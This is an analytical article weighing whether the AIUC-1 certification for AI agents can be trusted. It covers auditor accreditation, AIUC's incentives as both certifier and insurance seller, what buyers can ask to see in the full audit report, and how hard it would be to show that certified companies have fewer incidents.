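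The submission also refers to published scoping guidance, which bases the applicable requirements on the agent's capabilities, architecture and setting. The vendor still chooses the agent, but the guidance makes it harder to drop an awkward requirement after that choice.

Zeltser's second concern is that vendors choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business and may be lenient with clients. SOC 2 has the same problem. The Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants have warned that the push for high-volume SOC work, with promises of "fast and easy" reports, may reduce quality and objectivity.

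AIUC checks its auditors. Before Sensiba received full accreditation, AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. A witnessed audit is a good test of competence, though any firm will be careful while the accreditor is watching. No other body checks AIUC's auditors, whereas firms that certify companies against ISO 42001 are accredited by outside bodies. BSI, for example, holds accreditation from three.

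Zeltser's main concern is AIUC's incentives, because AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too generous. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents.

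The strength of that reason depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns commission, some of it contingent on results, on policies that a partner insurer carries, and doesn't take the full underwriting risk. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it isn't a neutral source, but AIUC also credits "leading insurers" with offering the policy in its own announcement about ElevenLabs.

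Suppose a policy costs $100,000 a year, and AIUC earns $15,000 in ordinary commission and $5,000 more if claims stay low. A $1 million claim would cost the insurer $1 million and AIUC $5,000. If the insurer blamed the certificate, AIUC could also lose the insurer's trust, which could hurt it far more. The founders' argument therefore has some force, but it would be much stronger if AIUC paid the claims.

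AIUC declares its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and writes that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement. It warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". It also distinguishes certification, which normally means meeting listed criteria, from assurance that the controls suit a particular deployment and work there. By that definition, the retailer can't get assurance about its own suppliers from another company's certificate.

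AIUC recommends that any assessment disclose its scope, the assessor's competence and conflicts of interest, the testing methods, the findings and the limitations. Researchers make a similar case. Even a rigorous evaluation may offer little insight if a company reports it selectively, as Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, argue. They propose attaching a standard summary of the context to every audit. A buyer can hold AIUC-1 to the same standard by asking for the full report. Zeltser suggests the first two of these requests, and the others concern third-party access:

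- the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered
- the results of the latest quarterly test
- the third parties whose access the auditor checked under E009, and the dates of the log samples
- whether the company chose the optional control on alerts, and what happened to last quarter's alerts
- any problems that the auditor found and the company hasn't fixed

If the vendor can't answer the third request, the buyer should treat the certificate as evidence about the agent's behaviour and judge the monitoring of suppliers separately.

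### Whether certified companies have fewer incidents

No published evidence shows that companies with an AIUC-1 certificate suffer fewer or smaller incidents than other companies. AIUC's chief executive cites the confidence of leading insurers, who offer cover to companies that earn the certificate. Their willingness to offer it is weak evidence that the certificate reduces losses, because insurers can also protect themselves through a policy's price, limits and exclusions.

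It is too early to expect good evidence on whether certification reduces third-party incidents. AIUC-1 dates from 2025, and E009 has been mandatory only since April 2026. A convincing comparison would also need many companies. Suppose 5% of uncertified companies have a serious incident through a third party each year, and certification halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would have to follow about 900 certified and 900 uncertified companies for a year. It would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek a certificate.

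The claims data that insurers already collect could provide an early indication. Insurers could publish the number of insured agents, the claims and the amounts paid, with a separate figure for incidents that began at a supplier. AIUC has urged financial institutions to classify incidents by source, harm, time to detection and the control that limited the loss. If certified companies reported their incidents the same way, buyers could at least see whether monitoring under E009 had caught any of them.
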